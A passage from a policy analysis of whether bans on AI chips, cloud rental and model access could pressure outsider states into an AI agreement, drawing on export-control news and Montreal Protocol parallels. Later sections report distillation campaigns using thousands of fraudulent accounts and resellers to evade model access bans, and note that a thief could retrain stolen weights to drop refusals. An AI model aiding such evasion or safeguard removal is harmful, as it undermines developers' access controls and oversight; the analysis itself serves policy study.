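About a third of these chips depend on foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese companies bought more than 10 million stacks of it before American controls began in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even that estimate may be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume and that Huawei was shipping its own HBM from an unnamed source.

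*Escape Velocity*, a forecast by the consultancy Futurum, is more optimistic about China, predicting that it will catch up in AI processors in 2027 or 2028. It cites Huawei's quarterly revenue from AI chips, which rose from $340 million in late 2023 to $4.73 billion at the end of 2025. *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, reports that Huawei has also brought its next chip forward by nine months, to early 2027. But Nvidia can't sell its best products in China, so Huawei's fast-growing sales are weak evidence that its chips are as good. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030.

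Chip production as a percentage of Nvidia's output matters most in a race to build more powerful AI. If the members of an AI agreement stopped building more powerful systems, the absolute amount of computing power outside the agreement would matter more. Huawei's production for 2026 would fill about ten more data centres the size of Horinger. Epoch AI calculates that, under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, at least half of what Nvidia is making now.

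### Did export controls slow China down?

The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In April 2025 it halted sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules. It reversed that decision three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

Washington has since offered licences for a much better chip, the H200. Exporters must show that sales to China will not reduce the manufacturing capacity available to American customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*. Chinese buyers must use the chips inside China. But Beijing has told its technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their operations abroad, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, so Chinese companies have almost nowhere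 to use an H200.

In early November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports, even though Chinese technology companies wanted them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so the stockpile has roughly two-thirds of the computing power of all the chips Huawei will make in 2026.

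The latest American rule on AI chip exports took effect on 19 November. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that it restricts sales to data centres in the more than 20 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Iran and North Korea. It also requires new licences for sales to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where the Commerce Secretary sees a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers will pass chips on. The licence requirement covers Singapore even though it had joined Pax Silica, the American partnership on AI supply chains. A government deciding whether to join an AI agreement might conclude that joining would not secure its supply of chips.

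People who think the controls worked can point to the small share of computing power that China produces and to its difficulties with memory and lithography. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that selling China the H200 could significantly erode the American lead. Others argue that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers they could not have won from Nvidia. Nvidia had 66 per cent of the Chinese market for AI processors in 2024, and analysts at the investment firm Bernstein expect its share to fall to about 8 per cent. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, expects Huawei and the smaller Chinese company Cambricon to dominate. DeepSeek plans a large order of Huawei chips for a new data centre, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*.

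Both sides may be right, because the controls affect different parts of the supply chain. Withholding finished chips gives Chinese designers a protected market, while withholding EUV machines and HBM limits what they can make for it. A Chinese company can also have a high market share during a severe shortage, since market share doesn't include chips that customers wanted but couldn't buy.

Nobody can observe how China's chip industry would have grown without the controls, and Beijing was already subsidising chipmakers well before 2022. Beijing also kept foreign chips out after Washington relaxed its rules, so lifting a ban may not undo the push for self-sufficiency that the ban encouraged. This is a reason for an AI agreement to include chipmaking equipment from the start, as the MIRI draft does.

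The American controls show the effects of denying China chips, but they are a poor test of a non-party trade ban because the United States never offered China a treaty it could join to get the chips back. A government that expects to be cut off whatever it does has a strong reason to build its own chip industry. It would have less reason if it believed it could regain access by accepting limits and inspections.

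### China outside or inside

If China stayed out of an AI agreement, members would have little left to deny it. China could lose the H200s that it is mostly refusing anyway, the older chipmaking equipment that members still sell it, and the chips its companies rent abroad. It could gain more by joining. For example, a tenth of Nvidia's 2026 output would be 2.3 million H100-equivalents, more than two and a half times what Huawei will make. But the agreement would restrict how China used those chips, and China would have to trust that the supply would last.

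Members could threaten to withhold ordinary chips as well. China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply as the United States, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. But a wider ban would cost members more and invite retaliation. In 2025 China restricted exports of several rare-earth metals, which manufacturers need for magnets, motors and chipmaking machines.

If China stayed outside the agreement, smaller countries would also have another possible supplier. Huawei has been exploring sales to Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). For now, Huawei cannot meet demand in China, so it has few chips to export. By 2030 it might have enough to supply several countries, and a government that did not want foreign inspectors could then buy Chinese chips and lose much less by staying out.

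If China joined, members would control every step of production, and outsiders would lose nearly all access to new AI chips. They could not buy the chips lawfully, and to make their own they would need machines, materials and memory that only members produce. Even established manufacturers need years to add capacity, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a paper from the American think tank CNAS. A country with few data centres might hardly notice the loss at first.

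The chip shortage also makes the threat of a ban believable. When demand for chips exceeds supply, a company that loses one customer can sell to another, so a ban costs the members very little. This could change if the agreement limited how much computing power members used. Chipmakers would then have unsold stock and would press their governments for exceptions.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, or about a third of all the computing power in the country. Its 90 per cent confidence range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

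Epoch AI reached this figure by averaging the results of two methods. For the first, it used indictments and press investigations to count chips missing from lawful trade, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then assumed that investigators find between 10 and 80 per cent of all smuggling, with a median of 25 per cent. At 25 per cent, the total would be about 1.1 million. After discounts for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have reached China, the median estimate was about 530,000.

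The other estimate started with dealers inside China, where selling the restricted chips is legal. Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers, probably between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each sold, probably between 204 and 12,000 a year. It then added chips that bypass dealers, which gave a median of about 700,000 chips.

Earlier studies came to similar totals. CNAS researchers estimated that smugglers took 140,000 chips to China in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk later put the cumulative total at 452,000 H100-equivalents. The agreement between the three estimates is weaker evidence than if they were independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI used part of the CNAS method.

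Customs records offer a more independent check. According to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The OPCW compares declarations of chemicals in the same way. Here too, some of the gap between the Chinese and Malaysian figures may be innocent, for example if the two countries count goods in transit differently.

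Chips also get through by other routes. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace restricted Nvidia chips to China, including some bought by universities.

In the largest American prosecution, the Justice Department indicted several employees of the server maker Supermicro for allegedly diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that was sending them on to China, including $510 million worth in April and May 2025. Most of the big cases have yet to be proved in court, but a plea deal in the Hao Global case covers 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China.

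Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites found the equivalent of only 86,000. House Democrats are now seeking records of an investigation into the matter, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

Countries on smuggling routes often lack the means to stop the smuggling. Malaysia has required permits for shipping American AI chips since 2025. In October 2026 it announced that it had intercepted servers worth $12.2 million, which the shipper had declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Their value equals about 0.4 per cent of the gap in the trade figures. On 1 December, a Malaysian minister asked the United States for the names of companies importing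 Nvidia chips, because Malaysia lacked proper records of them, according to CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026).

Smuggling on this scale has not let China catch up. Epoch AI doubts, in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, that smugglers could supply the millions of chips Chinese companies would need to come close to the largest American companies. But a few thousand chips could be enough for a smaller outsider that wanted to run a stolen model.

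### Could chips report where they are?

Members could make smuggling harder by requiring location checks on chips. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded question and times the answer. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A chip that answered a server in Kuala Lumpur that fast could not be in China. A slower answer would not show that the chip had been moved, since a busy network can also cause delays. A smuggler could disconnect the chip, but members would see that it had stopped responding and could ask its owner to produce it.

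Members of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make location checks compulsory for exported AI chips. The American rule of November 2026 instead requires exporters and data centres to find out whether anyone in an embargoed country owns or controls their customers.

### How long would old chips last?

An outsider's existing chips would keep running after a ban on new ones. If a tenth of them failed each year and the outsider could not replace any, it would still have 59 per cent after five years and 35 per cent after ten. If a fifth failed each year, it would have 33 per cent after five years. It could slow the decline by keeping spares, taking parts from broken servers and running its chips less hard.

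In an open race the country would fall behind much faster. World AI computing capacity has multiplied by about 3.3 each year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, a country with 10 per cent of that capacity and no new chips would have 3 per cent after a year and less than 1 per cent after two, even if none of its chips failed. Growth has been somewhat slower lately. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has multiplied by about 2.5 each year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

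If the members of an agreement instead kept their total capacity constant and a tenth of the outsider's chips failed each year, the outsider's share would fall only from 10 per cent to about 6 per cent over five years. A chip ban would therefore put the least pressure on outsiders under the strictest agreements.

Outsiders could also stockpile chips if they knew a ban was coming, as Chinese companies did with high-bandwidth memory before the US restricted its export in December 2024. The Montreal Protocol gave governments more than two years' notice of its first import ban. To avoid giving outsiders that much time, the proposals that rely on chips would have to start controlling sales while governments were still negotiating.

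### Chips, CFCs and Schedule 2 chemicals

AI chips have by far the most concentrated supply of the three goods and are the hardest for an outsider to learn to make. South Korea was quickly becoming self-sufficient in ozone-depleting chemicals before it joined the Montreal Protocol. Huawei, though backed by a very large state, is still far behind Nvidia four years after the controls began.

| | AI chips | CFCs | Schedule 2 chemicals |
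|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration of supply | One maker of EUV machines; TSMC makes almost all leading chips | Factories in many countries, including South Korea, India and China | Chemical companies in many countries |
| Substitutes | Chinese chips, which are slower and scarce; older chips | Few in 1987; cheaper than expected within several years | Weak mixtures and retail goods, which remain legal; other chemicals for some uses |
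| Detectability | Satellites can spot large data centres; a few servers are easy to hide | New gas looks like recycled gas; air samples reveal total emissions | Members' declarations can be compared; outsiders file none |
| Time to build own supply | Years even for established chipmakers | Short for a country with a chemical industry | Short for a country with a chemical industry |
| When the loss is felt | Gradually, as chips fail or fall behind | As equipment leaks and needs refilling | Once factories use up their stocks |

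Larger AI sites are easier to detect. Epoch AI estimated the capacity of the Horinger site partly from satellite images of its buildings and cooling equipment. The site draws about 170 megawatts. At the same efficiency, 1,000 H100-equivalents would draw about 2 megawatts, which would not stand out in an ordinary factory.

A ban on supplying AI chips would restrict what outsiders can buy. It is therefore closer to the Montreal Protocol's ban on selling CFCs to outsiders than to the Protocol's threat to South Korea's electronics sales. The ban on CFC sales did little to persuade India and China to join, because they could make their own CFCs.

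A better Huawei chip would make it easier for countries to stay out of an AI agreement, because they could use it to do the work that the agreement was meant to limit. Better substitutes for CFCs had the opposite effect, making it easier to join the Montreal Protocol.

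## How much would outsiders lose without foreign cloud services and AI models?

A country that rents most of its computing power from abroad could lose it within hours of a cloud ban. Losing access to foreign AI models would hurt less, because anyone with enough chips can run free models that are only some months behind the best. Members could also refuse to buy AI services from outsiders, but they could not recognise most goods made with an outsider's AI.

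### Renting chips in another country

A company can train a model on chips in another country without importing them. It opens an account with a cloud provider there, reserves the chips, and uploads its program and training data over an encrypted connection. When training ends, it downloads the weights, which takes about 13 minutes for a one-terabyte model over a 10-gigabit connection. The company then has the same model it could have trained at home on imported chips.

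For years, American export controls did not cover this trade. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that its export rules did not apply to supplying computing power over the internet. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley, data centres could therefore serve customers in countries that could not lawfully buy the chips.

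The Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, trained their latest language models in data centres in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia, according to a *Financial Times* investigation summarised by TechSpot. People with direct knowledge of the work said training moved steadily abroad after April 2025, when the US government tightened its chip controls. Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, also supplies computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

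Nobody has a good estimate of how much computing power Chinese companies rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a blog post from May 2026, gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents, and its author knows of no provider that discloses the figure to the public or the US government. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total at about 2.8 million, based on an estimate of demand. Renting could add about a quarter to China's computing power or more than triple it. Epoch AI leaves rented foreign chips out of its ownership figures for China, so those figures understate what Chinese companies can use.

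The United States could impose most of a cloud ban on its own. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the computing power that Epoch AI tracked at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. They use much of it themselves, so their share of the rental market could be different. A provider in a country outside the agreement could take on the customers they turned away, but a ban on chip sales would limit how many chips it could get.

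### The American rule of November 2026

The November rule on chip exports, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), also covers rented chips. It requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre in any foreign country if the sender knows the data centre will supply a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. A foreign subsidiary counts if its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places, so a Chinese company cannot avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

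A data centre that takes on such a customer after buying its chips also needs a licence. American export law treats a change in the use or user of a controlled item abroad as a transfer, even if the item stays where it is. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or stop serving them.

The rule applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 of them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that work together as one.

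This threshold would be far too high for the strictest proposed agreement. The MIRI draft treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, and 760 H100s could complete a run of that size in about 15 days. A company could also rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centres. If those data centres had no other customers covered by the rule, none of them would need a licence.

Splitting the work like this hinders training more than inference. Chips that train one model together must constantly exchange results, and long distances slow that exchange. Copies of a finished model can work separately, so ten small rentals are nearly as useful as one large one. A limit on large rentals therefore does more to stop an outsider from building a new model than from using one it already has.

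The rule also leaves Chinese companies free to build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, as Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags*. It works through chip exports, so it does not cover chips that stay in the country.

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access directly. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, it would apply where use of the technology "could pose a serious risk" to American security or foreign policy. The House of Representatives passed the bill on 12 January 2026. It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins, and Nanos and colleagues still listed it as pending in early December. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from an American AI policy institute, argues that the Senate version defines cloud services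 too narrowly.

When it announced the Senate version of the bill, Senator McCormick's office (2025) said that the bureau had no authority to require a licence for remote access. The bureau then wrote its rule without waiting for the bill. It did this by attaching the condition to the chips. Members of an AI agreement whose laws cover exports of goods but not services could do the same, but they would need another law for chips that never leave the country.

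### What a provider can see

A cloud provider can see who opened an account, who pays, where the customer connects from, how many chips it uses and how much data it moves. It normally can't see what the data means. The customer may encrypt its files, and some chips can encrypt data even while processing it. A provider that looked inside its customers' programs would also lose business, since companies rent chips expecting their work to stay private.

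Patterns of use give a cloud provider some clues about whether a customer is training a model or running one. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, with heavy traffic between them and little to the outside. A model that serves the public gets more requests during the day than at night. But developers now do much of their training by having a model attempt tasks and learn from the results, which can look a lot like inference. The provider also couldn't tell from these patterns whether a customer was running its own model, a free one or a stolen one.

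The American rule depends partly on such distinctions. It exempts the systems that online shops and social networks use to recommend products and videos, because the bureau does not consider them a comparable security threat. A provider therefore has to know whether a customer such as ByteDance is recommending videos or training a language model, and it may have little evidence besides the customer's word.

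It is easier to check who rents chips than what they are used for, but the renter may not be the real user. A company in a member country could rent chips and resell access to a company from a non-member country, much as an honest reseller might do for ordinary customers. The new rule's ownership checks would catch a subsidiary, but might miss an independent company that quietly resells its capacity.

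The investigation of Megaspeed shows how slow such checks can be. The Commerce Department began it in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, and American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed's sites. ABC News reported that the criminal inquiry was still open in November 2026.

Another bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced it in June 2026, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). It would help most with providers that already want to keep suspect customers out, because a provider that earns most of its income from them has little reason to report them.

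### A ban that works at once

A cloud ban reduces an outsider's computing power immediately, while a chip ban takes years because the outsider keeps the chips it already has. Suppose a country uses 100,000 H100-equivalents, of which it owns 40,000 and rents 60,000 from members, and a tenth of the chips it owns fail each year. If members ban only chip sales, it still has 96,000 after a year. If they also ban rentals, it has 40,000 on the first day and 36,000 after a year.

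A cloud ban is especially useful under a strict agreement, when a ban on new chips puts little pressure on outsiders. Outsiders can still lose access to rented chips as quickly as they would in an open race.

Like a chip ban, a cloud ban costs members little while chips are scarce, but some providers depend heavily on a few customers. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the research company SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the November rule. According to Nanos and colleagues, data centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks had put loans for related projects on hold. These companies would have good reason to lobby against a longer list of banned customers.

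A ban that a government can impose immediately is also easy to postpone or drop. The Treasury Secretary complained in November that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that the Commerce Secretary might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. An outsider could reasonably hope for a similar delay whenever members wanted something else from it. A treaty could make the threat more believable by setting the conditions for a cut-off in advance, so that providers would have to stop service without a new political decision.

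Fixed conditions would also reassure governments that fear an arbitrary cut-off. A government that rents chips depends on its supplier every day, without the several years of use it could count on if it bought them. Chatham House sees the growth of national AI projects, even in friendly countries, as a response to unpredictable American policy. If governments respond to the threat of a cut-off by building their own data centres, they have less to lose when members carry it out.

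Advance notice would help honest customers, such as a hospital that needs time to move its records, but it would also help a customer finish a prohibited project. A company renting 760 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations in about 15 days, so a 90-day notice period would allow five runs and nearly all of a sixth. The company would keep any weights it downloaded before its account was cut off. Members could give notice for ordinary computing and end large AI rentals immediately.

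### Developers that already refuse customers

Some companies already decide who may use their models partly by nationality. OpenAI's list of supported countries excludes China, and in July 2024 the company began blocking developers who connected from countries not on the list. Anthropic went further in September 2025. It extended its ban to companies more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported countries such as China, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore also lost access.

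Anthropic gave security reasons for the change. Chinese law can oblige a company to share data or help the intelligence services, and Anthropic argued that such companies could use its models for military purposes or to train rival models. Commercial interest may also have played a part, since the ban keeps Anthropic's models from competitors, although Anthropic also loses the business of the customers it refuses.

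These refusals are company policy, and a company can change them on its own. They also depend on where a customer is or who owns it, so a Chinese company cannot regain access by accepting limits on its AI work. Under a non-party trade ban, a country could gain access for its companies by joining the agreement, but only if developers in member countries then had to lift their own restrictions. Developers that distrusted a new member might resist that.

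Resellers weaken the refusals by opening accounts in a supported country, taking requests from customers elsewhere and passing the answers back. In February 2026, Anthropic described one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The network mixed suspicious requests with ordinary ones and could replace any account that Anthropic closed.

An occasional user can easily get access this way. A government that ran its tax office or its army on a foreign model would take a much greater risk, because its requests would pass through a middleman who could read them, and the service might stop at any moment. A ban on model access would therefore mainly deny outsiders a dependable supply, though some use would continue.

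### Free models as a substitute

Outsiders can legally use open-weight models instead, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. The best are Chinese. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. In December 2026 the best open-weight models were still some months behind.

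A seven-month gap matters a great deal to a company competing to sell the best model or an army facing a better-equipped enemy, but much less to a ministry that wants to translate documents or answer the public's questions. In the worked example of the tipping point, an outsider that could replace more than 70 per cent of its lost trade would stay out even if all the others had joined. Free models could well replace that much of what most governments get from foreign ones.

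But outsiders would need their own chips to run a free model, which customers with access to a hosted model don't. How many they need depends on how people use the model. Suppose a country has 10 million users and a model that uses 50 billion weights for each token. At two operations per weight, one token takes 10¹¹ operations. An H100 running at a tenth of its peak speed performs about 8.6 × 10¹⁸ operations a day.

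| Use | Tokens per person per day | Operations per day | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and short texts | 5,000 | 5 × 10²¹ | About 580 |
| Software agents working for hours | 1,000,000 | 10²⁴ | About 116,000 |

A country could run the first service on smuggled chips, but the second would need more chips than Huawei's data centre at Horinger has. A ban on model access does the most harm to countries that also lack chips and cannot rent them. On its own, such a ban would mostly affect people who want the best model.

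The ban would have even less effect if members published model weights themselves. A developer cannot effectively restrict a public download by nationality, because one person in a member country can copy the file and send it anywhere, and the developer cannot recall it later. If members published their best models after six months, outsiders with enough chips would never be more than six months behind.

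American law has moved away from controlling model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added an export control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models, but the government never enforced it. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule removed that control along with most of the rest of the framework. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, expect developers to openly release highly capable models if governments keep intervening as little as they do now.

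An AI agreement would need to restrict what models its own members publish before it could threaten to cut off outsiders' access to models. China would have to give up the most, because its companies have won users around the world by giving their models away. Even if China agreed, outsiders would keep the models already published, and these would fall no further behind if members had stopped developing more powerful ones.

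If China stayed out and kept publishing its models, the threat of withholding members' models would weaken each month. Suppose members stopped improving their models in December, when Chinese developers were seven months behind. If those developers kept up their pace, by July anyone could download a model as good as the members' best. After that, outsiders could get better models for free than the ones members were withholding.

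### Training on another model's answers

Developers without the best model can also learn from it through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. The developer sends the stronger model many questions, for example in mathematics or programming, and adjusts the weights of its own model until that model gives similar answers. The weaker model gains some of the stronger one's skill, even though the developer never sees the stronger model's weights.

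In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of doing this. It reported that they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its model, Claude. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of them, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. The same month, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was still trying to distil its models and was using intermediaries to hide the source of its requests.

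Both companies compete with the developers they accused, and both favour tighter controls on China. Only they have the account records, so others can't easily check the numbers. Still, 16 million exchanges over 24,000 accounts average only about 670 per account, which helps explain why a developer might take time to notice.

Judging by the same figures, distillation is no substitute for training a model in the first place. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, they would total 32 billion tokens. A developer that trains on 20 trillion tokens uses more than 600 times as many. Distillation can greatly improve a model's reasoning or programming, but the developer first needs a capable model to improve and the chips to train it.

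Distillation also requires access to the stronger model. A ban on that access would make distillation more expensive, because the developer would have to pay resellers and keep replacing closed accounts. The ban might slow China, the only likely outsider with several developers close to the frontier. For most other outsiders, it would be simpler to download a Chinese model that had already been distilled from the American ones.

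### Refusing AI services from outsiders

Members could also stop buying from outsiders. The main target would be companies that moved their data centres to a country without limits and sold access to users in member countries. If members blocked those sales, companies would gain much less by moving. The Montreal Protocol's ban on importing CFCs from outsiders served the same purpose.

Governments can restrict the use of a foreign service by forbidding banks to process payments for it, ordering app stores to remove its app and barring their own offices from using it. In January 2025, DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores as Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. Determined users can get round such measures by disguising their location, but a large company that has to explain its spending to auditors is less likely to try.

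But DeepSeek had published its model's weights, and Microsoft and Amazon soon offered it from their own data centres. To keep an outsider's models out completely, members would have to stop their own companies from running them. That might be justified if the models were dangerous, but it would put little economic pressure on an outsider that was giving them away.

Few outsiders would lose much from such a ban, because selling AI services abroad requires a good model and many chips, and apart from China hardly any likely holdout has both. The threat would matter to a country that hoped to become a haven for AI companies, but very little to North Korea.

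### Goods made with an outsider's AI

A ban on goods made with an outsider's AI would affect far more trade, because companies everywhere are starting to use AI in design, programming and administration. It would also be at least as impractical as the Montreal parties' abandoned rule on electronics cleaned with CFCs, because customs officers could not tell which goods had been made with that AI.

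Montreal's expert panel also advised against the rule because each product involved very little CFC. That reason is weaker for AI, because an outsider might use its model for most of the work on a new drug or a large computer program. Refusing such goods could cost the outsider a lot of money. Members would have more to gain from an AI version of the rule than the Montreal parties had from theirs, but would find it harder to enforce.

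Member countries could rely on paperwork instead of laboratory tests. An exporter would state which models it had used, and inspectors from member countries could examine its records. This might work for a few valuable products, such as medicines, whose makers already keep detailed records for regulators. It would not work for the millions of small programs and components that companies sell each other, because an employee can consult a model without telling anyone.

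Members could also put the burden of proof on the importer. Under an American law in force since 2022, customs officers presume that any goods from China's Xinjiang region were made with forced labour unless the importer proves otherwise. They can apply this rule because they only have to establish where the goods come from. If members presumed that every product from a non-party involved forbidden AI, they would in practice ban nearly all the non-party's exports.

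The November rule similarly warns that the United States may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion of its controls on remote access, whether or not AI was used to make the goods. Such restrictions are much easier to enforce than a ban on AI-made goods, and a country that sells clothes or cars to members may fear them more than losing access to a chatbot. But they would be harder to defend under trade law and would cost members more, since the outsider could restrict its own exports in return.

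A threat to ban AI-made goods might still influence a government that exports a lot, as the possible ban on electronics may have influenced South Korea. But governments considering an AI agreement could read the Montreal panel's findings and doubt that members would carry out the threat.

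## Would a trade ban draw in a state that has stolen weights or hopes to?

A trade ban might draw in a state that would use a stolen model mainly to help its economy, because running AI for millions of people takes far more chips than most outsiders own. It is much less likely to draw in a state that wants the model for cyberattacks or weapons research, since a few servers could be enough for that. Refusing model access would put little pressure on either state once it has the weights, because it can run the model itself, so members would have to rely mainly on withholding chips and rented computing power.

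### How well do developers protect their weights?

By early December 2026, no developer or government had publicly confirmed that a state had stolen a frontier model's weights. The lack of confirmation is only weak evidence that no such theft has happened, because a developer may not notice that its weights have been copied, and a government that had copied them would have good reason to keep it secret.

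Weights have leaked in other ways. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online. In early 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked a version of one of its models. The companies could not recall the leaked copies. Neither model was the best of its time, and no state is known to have been involved.

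The usual measure of protection for model weights is a five-level scale from RAND, an American research organisation. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 professional hackers looking for easy targets, and level 3 criminal gangs and ordinary insiders. Level 4 should stop most operations by the most capable states, and level 5 should stop their top-priority operations.

Security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3, according to a *Financial Times* investigation summarised by Mehta (2026) in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, said this was well below what they would need to defend against China. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* that Anthropic objected that RAND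 had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But in its August risk report, Anthropic had described the most sophisticated state attackers as "out of scope" for its safeguards, and added that no other frontier developer could stop them either.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* also puts the leading developers at about level 3, and mentions a hacker who reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023. In September 2026, researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian company, broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's model Claude, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). Getting into a company's systems is not the same as reaching its weights, but if a small company can get in, a state with thousands of hackers could probably get further.

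Developers have been improving their defences. In April 2026 Anthropic began a company-wide security effort, partly because its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. It moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work, reduced the number of accounts with access to the weights, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, according to its report *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Level 5 is much harder to reach, and *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, an earlier assessment, estimated that it could take five years of research and huge investment.

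### What a thief still needs

Stolen weights are a substitute for model access. A paying customer loses the model when the developer closes the account, but a state that holds the weights keeps it. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic learned that a few contractors had obtained a key that let them use its models, including Mythos Preview, without permission. It contained the problem within 90 minutes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, and nobody had taken any weights. If somebody had, Anthropic could not have shut off the copy.

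Stealing weights can also give a state more than it could get through trade. In August 2026 Anthropic was making heavy use of an unreleased model, "Model 2", that it had no plans to sell, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A trade ban cannot deprive a state of a model that members never offered it. A state can also retrain a stolen model to carry out requests that the developer's version would refuse.

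A state that has stolen a model's weights still needs chips to run them. Economists would call weights and chips complements, because having one makes the other more valuable. A country with a frontier model and too few chips has more use for additional chips than a country with no good model to run, so it loses more from a ban on chips and cloud services.

How much hardware the state needs depends on what it wants to do with the model. Suppose a stolen model has 2 trillion weights, stored at one byte each, for a total of 2,000 gigabytes. Running one copy would take at least 11 chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each (2,000 ÷ 192 = 10.4). In practice the operator would probably use two servers with eight chips each, because the text being processed also takes up memory. Storing each weight in half a byte would reduce the minimum to six chips, with some loss of quality.

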